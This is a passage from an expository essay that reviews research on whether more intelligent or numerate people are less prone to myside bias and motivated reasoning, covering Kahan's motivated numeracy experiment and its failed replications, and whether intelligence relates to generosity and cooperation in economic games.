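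Another of their experiments avoids this problem by randomly assigning people one of two versions of a question. One group read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the American government was considering banning it. The other group read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was just as dangerous, and that Germany was considering banning it. The statistic was true of the Explorer.

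| | German car in America | American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

The gap was as large among people of above-average ability as among the rest. Part of it may have causes other than national loyalty, since people may hesitate to say what another country's government should do, and they knew which American car was involved but not which German one. But if people of higher ability had been better at setting national loyalty aside, the gap should have been smaller among them.

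Stanovich did not expect this. In Quillette's *The Bias That Divides Us* (2019), he recalls that nearly every bias except myside bias was weaker in more intelligent people in his early studies with West. Yet Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, report seven studies in which many of the classic biases were also unrelated to ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that several of these biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a question, which may explain the difference. A participant has to see both versions of the car question to notice that they differ only in the country and make her answers match.

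### Correcting for an opinion and noticing the need to

Intelligence does help people avoid a closely related mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. People often deny that a conclusion follows from its premises because they don't believe the conclusion. Take the argument that everything people smoke is good for their health, that people smoke cigarettes, and that cigarettes are therefore good for their health. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises.

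Stanovich, West and Toplak attribute the difference to the instructions. In experiments on belief bias, researchers tell participants to suppose that the premises are true even if they seem false, and add that this is very important. The people who rated arguments about abortion got no such warning. To keep an opinion out of a judgement, a person must first notice that it might interfere, then hold it back while working through the argument. Intelligence helps with the second step, and in the belief bias experiments the instructions prompt the first. In ordinary life, people are rarely told to set their opinions aside, except in settings such as jury service.

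Perkins's students fit this explanation, since they could find objections when asked but seldom looked for any otherwise. Knowing good general advice did not make up for the lack of a prompt. Before they began, Perkins asked the 20 students for advice on how to think well, and five recommended weighing pros and cons. But the students who offered the most advice later gave a smaller share of arguments for the other side.

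If Stanovich and his colleagues are right, more intelligent people should be less biased when researchers tell them to be objective. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 bad arguments about subjects such as euthanasia, immigration and nuclear power, judging only how well each argument was justified. One argument was that the world should not use more nuclear power because splitting atoms is unnatural. On a scale from one to five, participants still rated bad arguments for their own side at 2.63 on average and bad arguments for the other side at 1.98.

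Marin and her colleagues also gave each participant a score that combined cognitive reflection, scientific reasoning, open-mindedness and distrust of intuition. High scorers were less likely to accept bad arguments for their own side (a correlation of −0.39) and only slightly less likely to accept those for the other side (−0.11). They were therefore less biased, as the correction claim predicts. But most people already rated the other side's bad arguments near the bottom of the scale, so high scorers had little room to rate them lower. The study also had no comparison group without the instruction, and the combined score is not a measure of intelligence.

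Other results fit the explanation less well. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested 404 American and Canadian adults for six biases, showing each person only one version of each problem. People of higher ability showed less belief bias, as expected. They also showed less outcome bias (judging a decision by how it happened to turn out) and were less influenced by irrelevant numbers when making estimates. Able people must therefore sometimes avoid a bias even when they cannot see what the researchers are comparing. But ability had no detectable effect on self-serving bias, the most obviously motivated of the six, in which people take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures.

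Open-mindedness, like intelligence, may not protect people from myside bias. Psychologists measure actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly, mostly by asking people whether they agree with statements about how to treat evidence. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that high scorers avoid many other errors, including superstition and belief in conspiracy theories. But according to *Metareasoning*, a 2025 editorial that discusses their work, high scores do not predict less myside bias, the bias one would most expect them to predict. One possible reason is that open-minded people also fail to notice that there is another view to consider.

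The Finnish results suggest another possibility. Open-minded participants were stricter with bad arguments for both sides, by about the same amount, so the gap in how strictly they judged their own side and the other hardly changed.

### Seeing bias in other people

People who believe they are unbiased have little reason to check whether they are. In 2002 Emily Pronin and her colleagues described several biases to people and asked how prone they and the average person were to each. Participants typically rated themselves less prone, an effect now known as the bias blind spot.

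West, Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that students who reported higher scores on college entrance tests had slightly larger bias blind spots, meaning a stronger tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. So did students who scored higher on cognitive reflection and open-mindedness. Both groups' performance on tests of bias gave little support to the idea that they really were less biased.

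The journalist Jonah Lehrer reported these results in the New Yorker under the title "Why Smart People Are Stupid". Commenting on the LessWrong forum post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a reader pointed out that, contrary to Lehrer's article, most biases in the original paper were weaker in people of higher ability. West and his colleagues had found only that intelligence does not make people better at seeing their own biases.

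Mandel and colleagues tested three explanations of the blind spot in two experiments with 1,057 adults. They measured ability with a test rather than self-reported entrance scores, which students may misremember or inflate. In both experiments, people of higher ability again had a slightly larger blind spot, with a correlation of 0.20.

The first explanation was that people with large blind spots are in fact less biased. The second experiment also measured participants' actual bias, and this bias did not account for the link between ability and the blind spot. The second explanation was that people judge themselves by looking inward, where bias is hard to see, and judge others by how people generally behave. Participants tended to do this only slightly, and the tendency hardly predicted the size of their blind spots.

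The evidence best supported the third explanation. In these experiments, the researchers first tell participants that psychologists have found a certain bias in people. A participant who accepts this will naturally say that the average person has the bias, but may still wonder whether she has it herself. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, and 50% rated themselves that high. Participants' ratings of themselves also varied more than their ratings of others, as one would expect if the description convinced them that other people were biased but left them unsure about themselves. In Pronin's original study, people thought one of their parents was about as biased as they were, so the blind spot may mostly appear when people judge a stranger they know only from the researcher's description.

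This explains why people have a blind spot on average, but it explains less well why the blind spot grows with ability. In the first experiment, more able people rated themselves as less biased than other participants rated themselves. In the second, their self-ratings were like everyone else's, but they rated the average person as more biased. Because the link between ability and the blind spot is small and had a different source in each experiment, it is weak evidence that intelligence makes people blind to their own motives. But neither experiment suggests that intelligence helps people see those motives.

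### Can students and short tests settle the question?

Much of this research used university students, who differ less in ability than people in general do. A narrow range makes any correlation smaller. If *r* is the correlation in the whole population, and *u* is the spread of ability among students divided by the spread in the population, the correlation to expect among students is

*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

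Suppose intelligence reduces myside bias, with a correlation of −0.30 in the whole population, and the spread of intelligence among students is two thirds of the population's. The formula then gives a correlation of about −0.21 among students, so the narrow range would weaken the correlation but not hide it.

Unreliable measurement weakens the expected correlation further. A reliable measure gives people similar scores each time they take it, and the expected correlation has to be multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Perkins found that the number of arguments people gave on one issue correlated at only about 0.36 with the number they gave on another. If scores for bias are no more reliable than that, and the ability test has a reliability of 0.8, the −0.21 shrinks to about −0.11. A study of 100 students would usually miss an effect that small, because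 a correlation has to be about 0.2 to be statistically significant in a group of that size.

The evidence that intelligence is unrelated to bias towards one's own side is stronger than a single small study finding no link, which would be poor evidence. Three of Stanovich and West's experiments had more than 1,200 participants in total, and several of the correlations in this research were zero, not just small. If intelligence greatly reduced this bias, studies would probably have shown it by now, but they might have missed a small reduction.

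The best recent evidence from a broad sample comes from Germany. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, recruited 446 and then 1,359 adults to match the population in education, voting, age and sex. Participants judged whether 20 claims about climate and migration were true. For half of the claims the correct answer suited the left, and for half it suited the right. For example, it is true that building an electric car takes more energy than building a petrol one, which suits the right. It is false that Germany emits much less carbon dioxide per person than China, which suits the left. The measure of bias was

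*b*′ = *z*(share correct where the answer suits the right) − *z*(share correct where it suits the left)

where *z* turns a percentage into a standard score, which is 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60% and about 0.84 for 80%. Someone who got 60% right on the first kind and 80% on the second would score −0.59, a lean to the left. Ignoring the minus sign gives the strength of the lean.

In the larger sample, how strongly people leaned towards their own side was almost unrelated to education (a correlation of 0.01) and weakly related to political knowledge (0.15), with more knowledgeable people leaning slightly more. The measure's reliability in the first sample was 0.65, which is too high for measurement error to have hidden a large effect. But Stolp and colleagues did not test intelligence, and education is only a rough substitute for it. Their measure also can't distinguish people who resist unwelcome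 facts from people who have never come across them.

They found that people who leaned left on climate tended to lean left on migration too, but how strongly they leaned on one subject barely predicted how strongly they leaned on the other (a correlation of 0.10). People may not have a general level of bias that intelligence could raise or lower. How biased they are may depend more on how much they care about the particular subject. Stanovich's smokers and drinkers, for example, presumably cared about different risks.

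### From "no less biased" to "more biased"

None of this shows that intelligent people are *more* biased than others. Apart from Perkins's first two groups, the evidence for greater bias comes mostly from research on political knowledge or on numeracy and polarisation. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* tested whether people who score higher on cognitive reflection are more inclined to believe statements that suit their party. Its best estimate was that they are slightly more inclined to do so, with a 92% probability that the effect runs in that direction. The researchers had set a threshold of 95% in advance, so they reported no reliable effect.

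Studies of open-mindedness show that such a result can easily mislead. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, open-mindedness was barely linked to myside bias among Americans once the researchers controlled for party. Democrats and Republicans differed on some of the measures, and without that control, open-minded people appeared more biased, contrary to the researchers' predictions.

Even if more intelligent people do show more myside bias, that might not be a flaw in their reasoning. Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025), in *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, report three studies in which people high in open-mindedness, intellectual humility and enjoyment of thinking showed stronger myside bias but judged arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that such people have already thought the subject through, so the prior beliefs behind their ratings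 may be well founded.

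## Does skill with numbers make partisans more polarised?

The best-known evidence that more capable people are more biased towards their own side comes from an experiment about skin cream and gun control. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, ran it with three colleagues in 2013. He wanted to know why Americans keep disagreeing about questions that researchers can investigate, such as whether burning fossil fuels warms the planet.

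### Why a false belief can be worth having

One explanation is that many people can't follow the evidence. If that fully explained the disagreement, partisans who are good with numbers should disagree less than other partisans do, as the correction claim predicts. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) defend a different explanation, which starts from what an ordinary person has to lose.

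Suppose a mechanic lives in a town where almost everyone thinks climate change is a hoax. He loses nothing by wrongly agreeing with them, like Bénabou and Tirole's voter with her comfortable belief about tariffs, but if he disagrees he may lose friends, customers and the trust of people he relies on. He therefore has a good reason to believe what his neighbours believe. Kahan and colleagues use the term "identity-protective cognition" for motivated reasoning that keeps a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they value.

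Kahan also predicts that numerate partisans will end up further apart than other partisans. Numerate people gain as much as anyone else from agreeing with their group, and finding out what the group thinks takes no skill with evidence. But when figures seem to go against the group, a numerate person can search them for a more favourable answer, and other people often can't.

Kahan and colleagues expect this only on the few subjects where people's positions have come to signal which group they belong to. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and the researchers think able people make better use of the science on questions like that. If millions reason as the mechanic does on the subjects that do divide people, the country will be slow to agree on the facts.

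The weak point in this argument is that neighbours can punish the mechanic only for what he says, so he could avoid trouble by believing the scientists and keeping quiet. Kahan has to assume that sincere belief is easier or safer than pretence, much as Trivers did in his account of lying. It also isn't obvious why the pressure should affect answers to an online survey that no neighbour will see. If it does, protecting the group's beliefs must have become a habit.

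### Skin cream and handguns

Kahan and colleagues recruited 1,111 American adults through a polling company. Participants first took a nine-question numeracy test, which included the three questions of the original Cognitive Reflection Test. They got 3.7 right on average. Each then saw the results of one invented study. In one version, medical researchers had given some patients a new cream for skin rashes and left others untreated, and counted how many in each group got better or worse over two weeks:

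| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse.

Most people answer such questions with one of two shortcuts. Some compare 223 with 75 and conclude that the cream works because most people who used it improved. But rashes often clear up without treatment, so this result has to be compared with that of the untreated patients. Others compare 223 with 107 and conclude that the cream works because more patients improved with it than without it. But more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without it, so more of them would have improved even if the cream had done nothing.

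The right method is to compare the share of each group that improved:

- With the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 74.8%
- Without it: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 83.6%

People who used the cream were therefore less likely to get better. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants got it wrong, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

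For some participants, the researchers swapped the headings "got better" and "got worse", so that the figures showed the cream to be effective. Others saw the same four numbers presented as data on cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns now gave the numbers of cities where crime had fallen and where it had risen. The researchers swapped these headings too for half the participants, so that the figures supported the ban in only one of the two versions.

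On the skin cream problem, 75% of the most numerate tenth of participants answered correctly, and politics made no difference. On the gun problem, only 57% of the most numerate tenth did. To see why, Kahan and colleagues used a regression to compare someone who got seven numeracy questions right with someone of the same politics who got three right. The 2013 working paper on the experiment gives the more numerate person's advantage in percentage points:

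| | Correct answer suited their politics | Correct answer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

Numeracy helped people a good deal when the right answer was welcome, but its advantage was too small to distinguish from zero when the answer was unwelcome.

As a result, the less numerate partisans were 25 points more likely to be right when the answer suited them than when it didn't, and the more numerate ones were 45 points more likely. The 20-point difference between these gaps is the interaction term *b*₃ from the hypothetical experiment described earlier, and it is close to the 25 in the amplification row of that table. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 36, so the effect, if real, could be anything from slight to very large.

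Kahan and colleagues think the numerate participants did the hard calculation only when they disliked the answer a shortcut gave. A numerate Democrat who glanced at the table and thought the ban had failed would keep working until she found that it had succeeded. If it seemed at first to have succeeded, she would stop there and get the problem wrong. Dawson and colleagues' students behaved similarly, reasoning better about a claim that they would die young.

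When the right answer fit their party's view, the less numerate participants did much worse than the more numerate. Participants therefore did not simply pick their party's answer without looking at the numbers, since the two groups would then have done equally well.

Kahan and colleagues don't regard any of this as irrational, because people who want to stay on good terms with their group are using their skill to get what they want. But this defence covers only instrumental rationality, which is about how well reasoning serves a person's goals. The numerate Democrat who stopped too soon still misread the evidence, though she had the skill to correct her mistake.

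### A wish or an expectation?

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) point out in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* that experiments of this kind often fail to separate people's loyalty to a group from their prior beliefs about the facts. For example, someone who wants gun bans to reduce crime usually also believes that they do.

Prior beliefs could produce Kahan's result even if people didn't want a particular answer. A bookkeeper who expects a total of about $5,000 and gets $4,980 moves on to the next page, but if she gets $9,000 she adds the column up again. In the same way, someone who expects gun bans to work will check again when a table seems to show that they fail. Checking again helps only people who can do the calculation, so the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers would be widest among the most numerate.

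One of Kahan's own results fits this explanation. People of average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to solve the gun problem when the correct answer was that crime had risen than when it had fallen. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected the ban to be ineffective. If so, expectations strongly affected the answers of people with no strong party loyalty to protect.

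Expectations may not explain everything, because loyalty can bias people by itself, as Hubeny and colleagues found when they created Spanish and Greek teams at random. But separating the effects of loyalty and expectations in Kahan's experiment would require asking people beforehand what they believed about the policy.

### The replications

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) were among the first to report that they could not replicate the result. Their participants were biased, but the more numerate ones were no more biased than the rest.

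Kahan objected that Ballarini and Sloman had too few participants, that the participants varied too little in numeracy and politics, and that the design differed from his. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces their correspondence. Sloman at first agreed that he and Ballarini had not failed to replicate any specific study of Kahan's. He later stood by the claim that they had failed to replicate Kahan's finding, arguing that they had tested the same hypothesis in a similar way, given each person more problems to solve, and fully expected to find what Kahan found.

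The psychologist Mark Brandt took Kahan's side in a guest post on Kahan's website. Brandt (2017) noted in *Key Insight* that Ballarini and Sloman started with 66 students, only 1% of whom were conservative. Giving each student more problems makes it easier to detect differences between types of problem, but it helps much less in detecting differences between more and less numerate people, because that depends on how many of each take part. He concluded that the study is little evidence for or against Kahan's effect, which seems right.

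Kahan and Peters replied in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated*. They also repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and got the same result. That makes it less likely that the original finding was a fluke, although a replication by other researchers would have been more persuasive.

Other researchers have mostly not found the effect. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent study that found it, six that didn't and three with mixed results. Nurse and Grant found it when they tested 504 Australians on climate change. The studies that failed to find it include Ballarini and Sloman's and studies about refugees and Covid-19.

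Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, had counted more successes than Stagnaro and colleagues did. These included work by Washburn and Skitka on subjects such as health care and same-sex marriage, and three studies of firearms by Khanna and Sood. Neither appears in any category on Stagnaro's list. The counts differ partly because researchers use "motivated numeracy" for two different findings. Connor and colleagues wrote that they had reproduced the effect in their own experiment, but they meant only that people misread figures they disliked. They found no sign that the bias was greater among more numerate people, so Stagnaro and colleagues count the experiment as a failure.

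Connor and colleagues gave 746 participants, mostly British, Kahan's numbers with a story about immigration and terrorism. The study has its own weaknesses. They had planned for 1,600 participants but couldn't afford that many. They also asked participants to spend ten minutes researching the subject online before answering, which might have changed how they reasoned. The numeracy test was rather easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it may not have distinguished the most numerate people well.

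In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) used a design that gives every participant a bias score. They showed first 556 and then 1,198 people in Britain two invented studies of stricter rules on carbon dioxide. Emissions fell in one study and rose in the other, so anyone who gave the same answer to both had misread at least one. More numerate participants were better at seeing that the studies had opposite results. But participants' mistakes tended to favour the policy they already preferred, and this tendency was no weaker or stronger among the more numerate.

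### The largest test

Kahan had argued that only a large sample of typical Americans could provide a fair test. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original experiment, from a panel that researchers use to represent the American population. They checked with Kahan or one of his co-authors that the panel was representative enough, and published their plan in advance.

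Each participant received one of five subjects at random: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their position on that subject and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read about a study comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not, and interpreted a table with the same four numbers Kahan had used.

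People were biased, answering correctly 9.3 percentage points more often when the correct answer suited their politics. But the same increase in numeracy was associated with a gain of 11.1 points when the correct answer suited their politics and 11.0 points when it went against them. The interaction between numeracy and political fit was almost exactly zero, as the independence claim predicts.

On gun control, Kahan's own subject, the result tended in the opposite direction from his. The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it. This fits the correction claim, but the interaction was not statistically significant. Only about 470 people saw the gun problem, fewer than in Kahan's experiment, so this part of the study is weak evidence on its own. Taxation came closest to Kahan's pattern, but that result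 wasn't significant either. With five subjects, a little variation in both directions is to be expected by chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues tested the explanation from prior beliefs by asking people beforehand what effects they thought the policy had. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their prior belief. Controlling for this reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. Both expectations and loyalties seem to have affected the answers, but neither had more effect on numerate people than on others. Prior beliefs may be a good explanation for greater polarisation among numerate people, as Tappin and colleagues proposed, but that pattern usually doesn't appear.

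It is unclear why Kahan found the pattern twice. Perhaps the 2013 argument over guns had some feature that the later studies missed, such as the widespread expectation that bans would fail. The difficulty of the problem can't be the reason, since Stagnaro and colleagues used the same numbers. Because the effect appears only in some samples and on some subjects, it can't be a general result of being good with numbers. The larger and more varied test deserves more weight, and in it numerate people read unwelcome figures more accurately than less numerate people did.

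### News, persuasion and a quiz in three countries

Interpreting a table is an unusual task, and three studies from 2026 looked at more familiar ones. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) had 504 people in Britain rate almost 5,000 news messages in all. On both political and non-political subjects, participants favoured messages that suited their views. On political subjects, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were probably a little less biased, the opposite of what Kahan's theory implies. *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), a summary that accompanies the data, puts the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of this link, but the published abstract adds that any link is likely to be small. The study also measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, but the results were inconclusive about whether it made a difference.

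Kahan's mechanic risks his reputation when he talks to other people, so ability might matter more when people communicate than when they answer privately. *Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (2026) reports two experiments in which people communicated about flawed scientific evidence on polarised subjects. If more able people used their skill selectively, they would be more likely than others to expose flaws in evidence against their view and pass over flaws in evidence for it. The more able participants slanted what they wrote towards their prior beliefs, but no more than the less able did, and their accounts were generally more accurate and open about the evidence.

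In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) tested 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and Britain. Unlike most researchers in this area, they used a proper ability test, made up of pattern puzzles. They also gave participants a 16-question news quiz, with a small payment for correct answers, and asked their opinions on each subject. On each disputed subject, half the answers suited one side and half suited the other. For example, one question was whether more than 20% of Britain's population is Muslim. The answer is no, which is unwelcome to someone who thinks Britain has let in too many Muslims.

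Participants answered about 40% of questions correctly when the right answer was unwelcome, and 18 percentage points more when it was welcome. For each extra puzzle a person solved, out of 12, their accuracy was about one percentage point higher on both kinds of question. More able people therefore knew or guessed more of the facts they disliked, but the gap between the two kinds of question stayed the same.

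Cefala and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked at each subject separately. This table shows how the gap changed, in percentage points, with each additional puzzle solved and each additional level of education on a five-level scale. Plus signs mean more bias, and asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Subject | One more puzzle solved | One more level of education |
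|---|---|---|
| Science and public health | +0.7 | +4.1* |
| Climate and environment | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| Immigration | +0.4 | −4.5* |
| Inequality | −1.4* | −0.3 |

More educated people were more biased about science and less biased about immigration. Both results are unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the eight comparisons in the table. An overall average of about zero can therefore hide bias that rises with education on one subject and falls on another.

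In a second round, participants saw each question again with a hint that was right three times out of four. When the hint contradicted their first answer, they changed it only 31% of the time, although about half their first answers had been wrong. They were slightly less willing to give up an answer that suited their views.

The evidence on entrenchment is mixed. People who solved more puzzles were generally more willing to change their answers, which counts against entrenchment. On science, however, they seemed to favour welcome hints over unwelcome ones more than other people did. That result is shaky, because it was significant in one analysis but narrowly missed significance in another, which had only 789 people. The effect looks stronger when Cefala and colleagues exclude everyone who favoured unwelcome hints, but this is weak evidence because it selects people for the bias being measured.

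### Why science might be different

Cefala and colleagues found that more able people held stronger opinions about science, and suggest that these opinions are part of how such people see themselves. A graduate may think of trusting scientists as something people like her do, and feel uncomfortable about a fact that embarrasses scientists. If this is right, education gives people a stronger motive on this subject rather than a greater ability to serve the motive they already had. Kahan's theory would need education to increase that ability, since he assumed that everyone gains equally from siding with their group.

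The quiz's design may make graduates look more biased than they are. Its science questions covered controversial subjects on which rumours are common. In ordinary life, someone who hears a rumour about a vaccine or a phone mast and sides with the official view will usually be right. But Cefala and colleagues balanced the questions so that the official view was right only half the time. Educated people are more likely to have learned to side with the official view, and anyone who did so throughout the quiz would do well on one half of the questions and badly on the other, and so would look biased.

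Both could be partly true. Asking people how confident they were might help tell the explanations apart, since someone relying on a rule of thumb should be ready to drop it when a hint contradicts it. Either way, the significant result for science in the first round came from education, only a rough substitute for intelligence, and not from the puzzle test.

Cefala and colleagues also think that hard questions leave more room for bias than easy ones. They compare their 18-point gap with a gap of about two points in an easier American news quiz. People's opinions can influence their answers mainly when they are guessing, and someone who knows the answer has little need to guess.

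### Disagreement outside the experiments

Kahan's theory drew much of its appeal from opinion surveys. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans with more scientific knowledge or education disagree more about subjects such as climate change than those with less. This pattern holds regardless of the experiments' results. *Analytic thinking and political belief updating* calls it surprising and says that greater bias among sophisticated people could explain it, but notes that most of the experiments measure how people judge new information, not what they believe after seeing it.

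The gap has other possible causes. People who follow politics closely know their party's positions better, and may adopt them on subjects they haven't studied. They may also have chosen their party because of its positions. And they read more, often in newspapers that favour their own side.

Reading more can push people apart even if everyone is equally biased. Suppose Democrats and Republicans all start out thinking there is a 50% chance that their party is right about some policy, then read equally good reports on both sides. Each report that favours their party multiplies their odds that it is right by 1.5, and each report against it divides those odds by 1.4, so everyone treats welcome evidence as slightly stronger than it is.

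Someone who reads two reports on each side will end up 53% sure that her party is right, while someone who reads thirty on each side will be 89% sure. If a pollster asks how likely it is that the Democrats are right, Democrats and Republicans who read two reports on each side will differ by about 7 points, and those who read thirty will differ by about 78. If people who read more also tend to be better educated, educated partisans will appear much further apart in the survey than less educated ones, even though they judged each report exactly as everyone else did.

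## Are more intelligent people less selfish?

Research on biased beliefs can't show whether intelligent people are more selfish than others, because someone can interpret data fairly and still keep the cash from a wallet she finds. Researchers have to look at what people do, preferably when doing the decent thing means giving something up.

### Giving

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measured altruism by asking people how willing they were to give to good causes and how much they would donate from a sum of money. People also rated their own mathematical ability from 0 to 10, but were not tested on it. Each extra point went with a 0.044 standard deviation increase in altruism, so a five-point difference went with about a fifth of a standard deviation. The link was positive in almost every country.

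People who rated themselves highly at mathematics also described themselves as more trusting, more patient, more willing to take risks, and readier both to return favours and to take revenge. Mathematical ability may be correlated with all of these traits, or some people may just give high ratings to any statement about themselves.

Able people also tend to earn more, so they can more easily afford to be generous, but income doesn't seem to fully explain their generosity. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites research in which people with greater verbal ability were more likely to give to charity, and gave more, even after controlling for income, wealth and education. But giving can serve a selfish motive. Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte suggested in 2007 that generosity advertises intelligence, because an able person can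 more easily earn the money back. If so, some able people give to gain status.

Reasoning may affect where people give more than how much they give. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos et al., 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, and 176 members of the public. Effective altruists belong to a movement that uses evidence to find out which donations do the most good. The effective altruists in the study reported giving away about 16% of their income, compared with 10% for the organ donors and 4% for the public.

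The effective altruists scored higher than the public on cognitive reflection, but the organ donors scored lower, so people can evidently make great sacrifices without being unusually reflective. In both groups of altruists, those who scored higher on a combined measure of reasoning chose effective charities more often in an experimental task. Yet the effective altruists who scored higher on open-mindedness reported giving less money and time in real life. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may sometimes lead people to think of other uses for the money. Both groups were small and unusual, and people who enjoy reasoning about charity are more likely to become effective altruists in the first place.

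### Cooperation that pays and cooperation that doesn't

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had students solve pattern puzzles and then, without telling them why, put high and low scorers in separate sessions. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. A player earned these points, which the researchers turned into money:

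| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

If they play only once, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. But here, after every round, there was a 75% chance that the same two students would play another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Suppose a student's partner will cooperate until she defects, and will then defect for the rest of the game. Her expected earnings are:

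- If she always cooperates: 48 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 192
- If she always defects: 50 + (0.75 × 25) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 125

She should cooperate with this partner even if she cares about nobody but herself.

The high and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80–90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%. The low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but lost them their partner's cooperation. The high scorers don't seem to have been any kinder. They punished defection at least as readily, and students in both groups were about equally likely to say they had cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice.

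In another version of the game, the chance of a further round was only 50%. Cooperating could still earn a player more points, but the odds were worse. A student who cooperates until her partner defects loses 13 points whenever she meets someone who always defects. If all the other partners use her strategy, she comes out ahead in the longer game when they make up at least 16% of partners, but in the shorter game they must make up at least 38%. In all but one of the sessions with the shorter game, high scorers cooperated about as little as low scorers.

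This looks like far-sighted self-interest. The high scorers were better at seeing where cooperation would lead, or at sticking to a plan, and they cooperated less when it was less likely to benefit them. That fits the service claim, although their partners benefited too.

Strangers who play a game once and anonymously don't have this reason to cooperate, so anyone who gives up money in it must want something besides money or be acting from habit. Proto and colleagues describe an experiment by Stephen Burks and others in which one person could send money to another, who could then send some back. More able people sent more. When replying, they returned more than others did to people who had trusted them and less to people who hadn't. They may have sent more because they expected to profit from a generous reply. But sending money back earned them nothing, which suggests that they cared about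 fairness.

The evidence is less clear when one person alone decides how to divide money with a stranger. *Too smart to be selfish?* (Chen et al., 2013) found that students with higher math scores on a college entrance test gave more, but those with higher college grades gave less.

Intelligent people may also behave differently when they know their partner is less intelligent. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent players then had less trust in less intelligent partners, and cooperation suffered. In another game, both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome. In one version of that game, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

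### Does thinking make people selfish?

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak suggested in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) that people's first impulse is to cooperate, and that they become more selfish when they stop to think. In their main experiments, four strangers each received 40 cents and could put any of it into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each cent a person contributed returned only half a cent to her. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least that long.

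Rand and his colleagues argued that people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, where they meet the same people again. Someone who stops to think notices that nobody in this game can reward or punish her. If they are right, reflection strengthens the effect of self-interest, which is the opposite of the correction claim.

Twenty-one laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment in 2017. About two thirds of the people under pressure failed to answer within ten seconds. When the researchers left out everyone who had broken the time limits, as Rand and his colleagues had done, those who decided quickly contributed 10 percentage points more than the others. When they counted everybody, the difference disappeared. People who manage to answer in ten seconds may differ from people who don't; for example, they may be surer that they want to cooperate.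 Leaving out the slow ones can therefore make time pressure appear to increase generosity when it has no effect.

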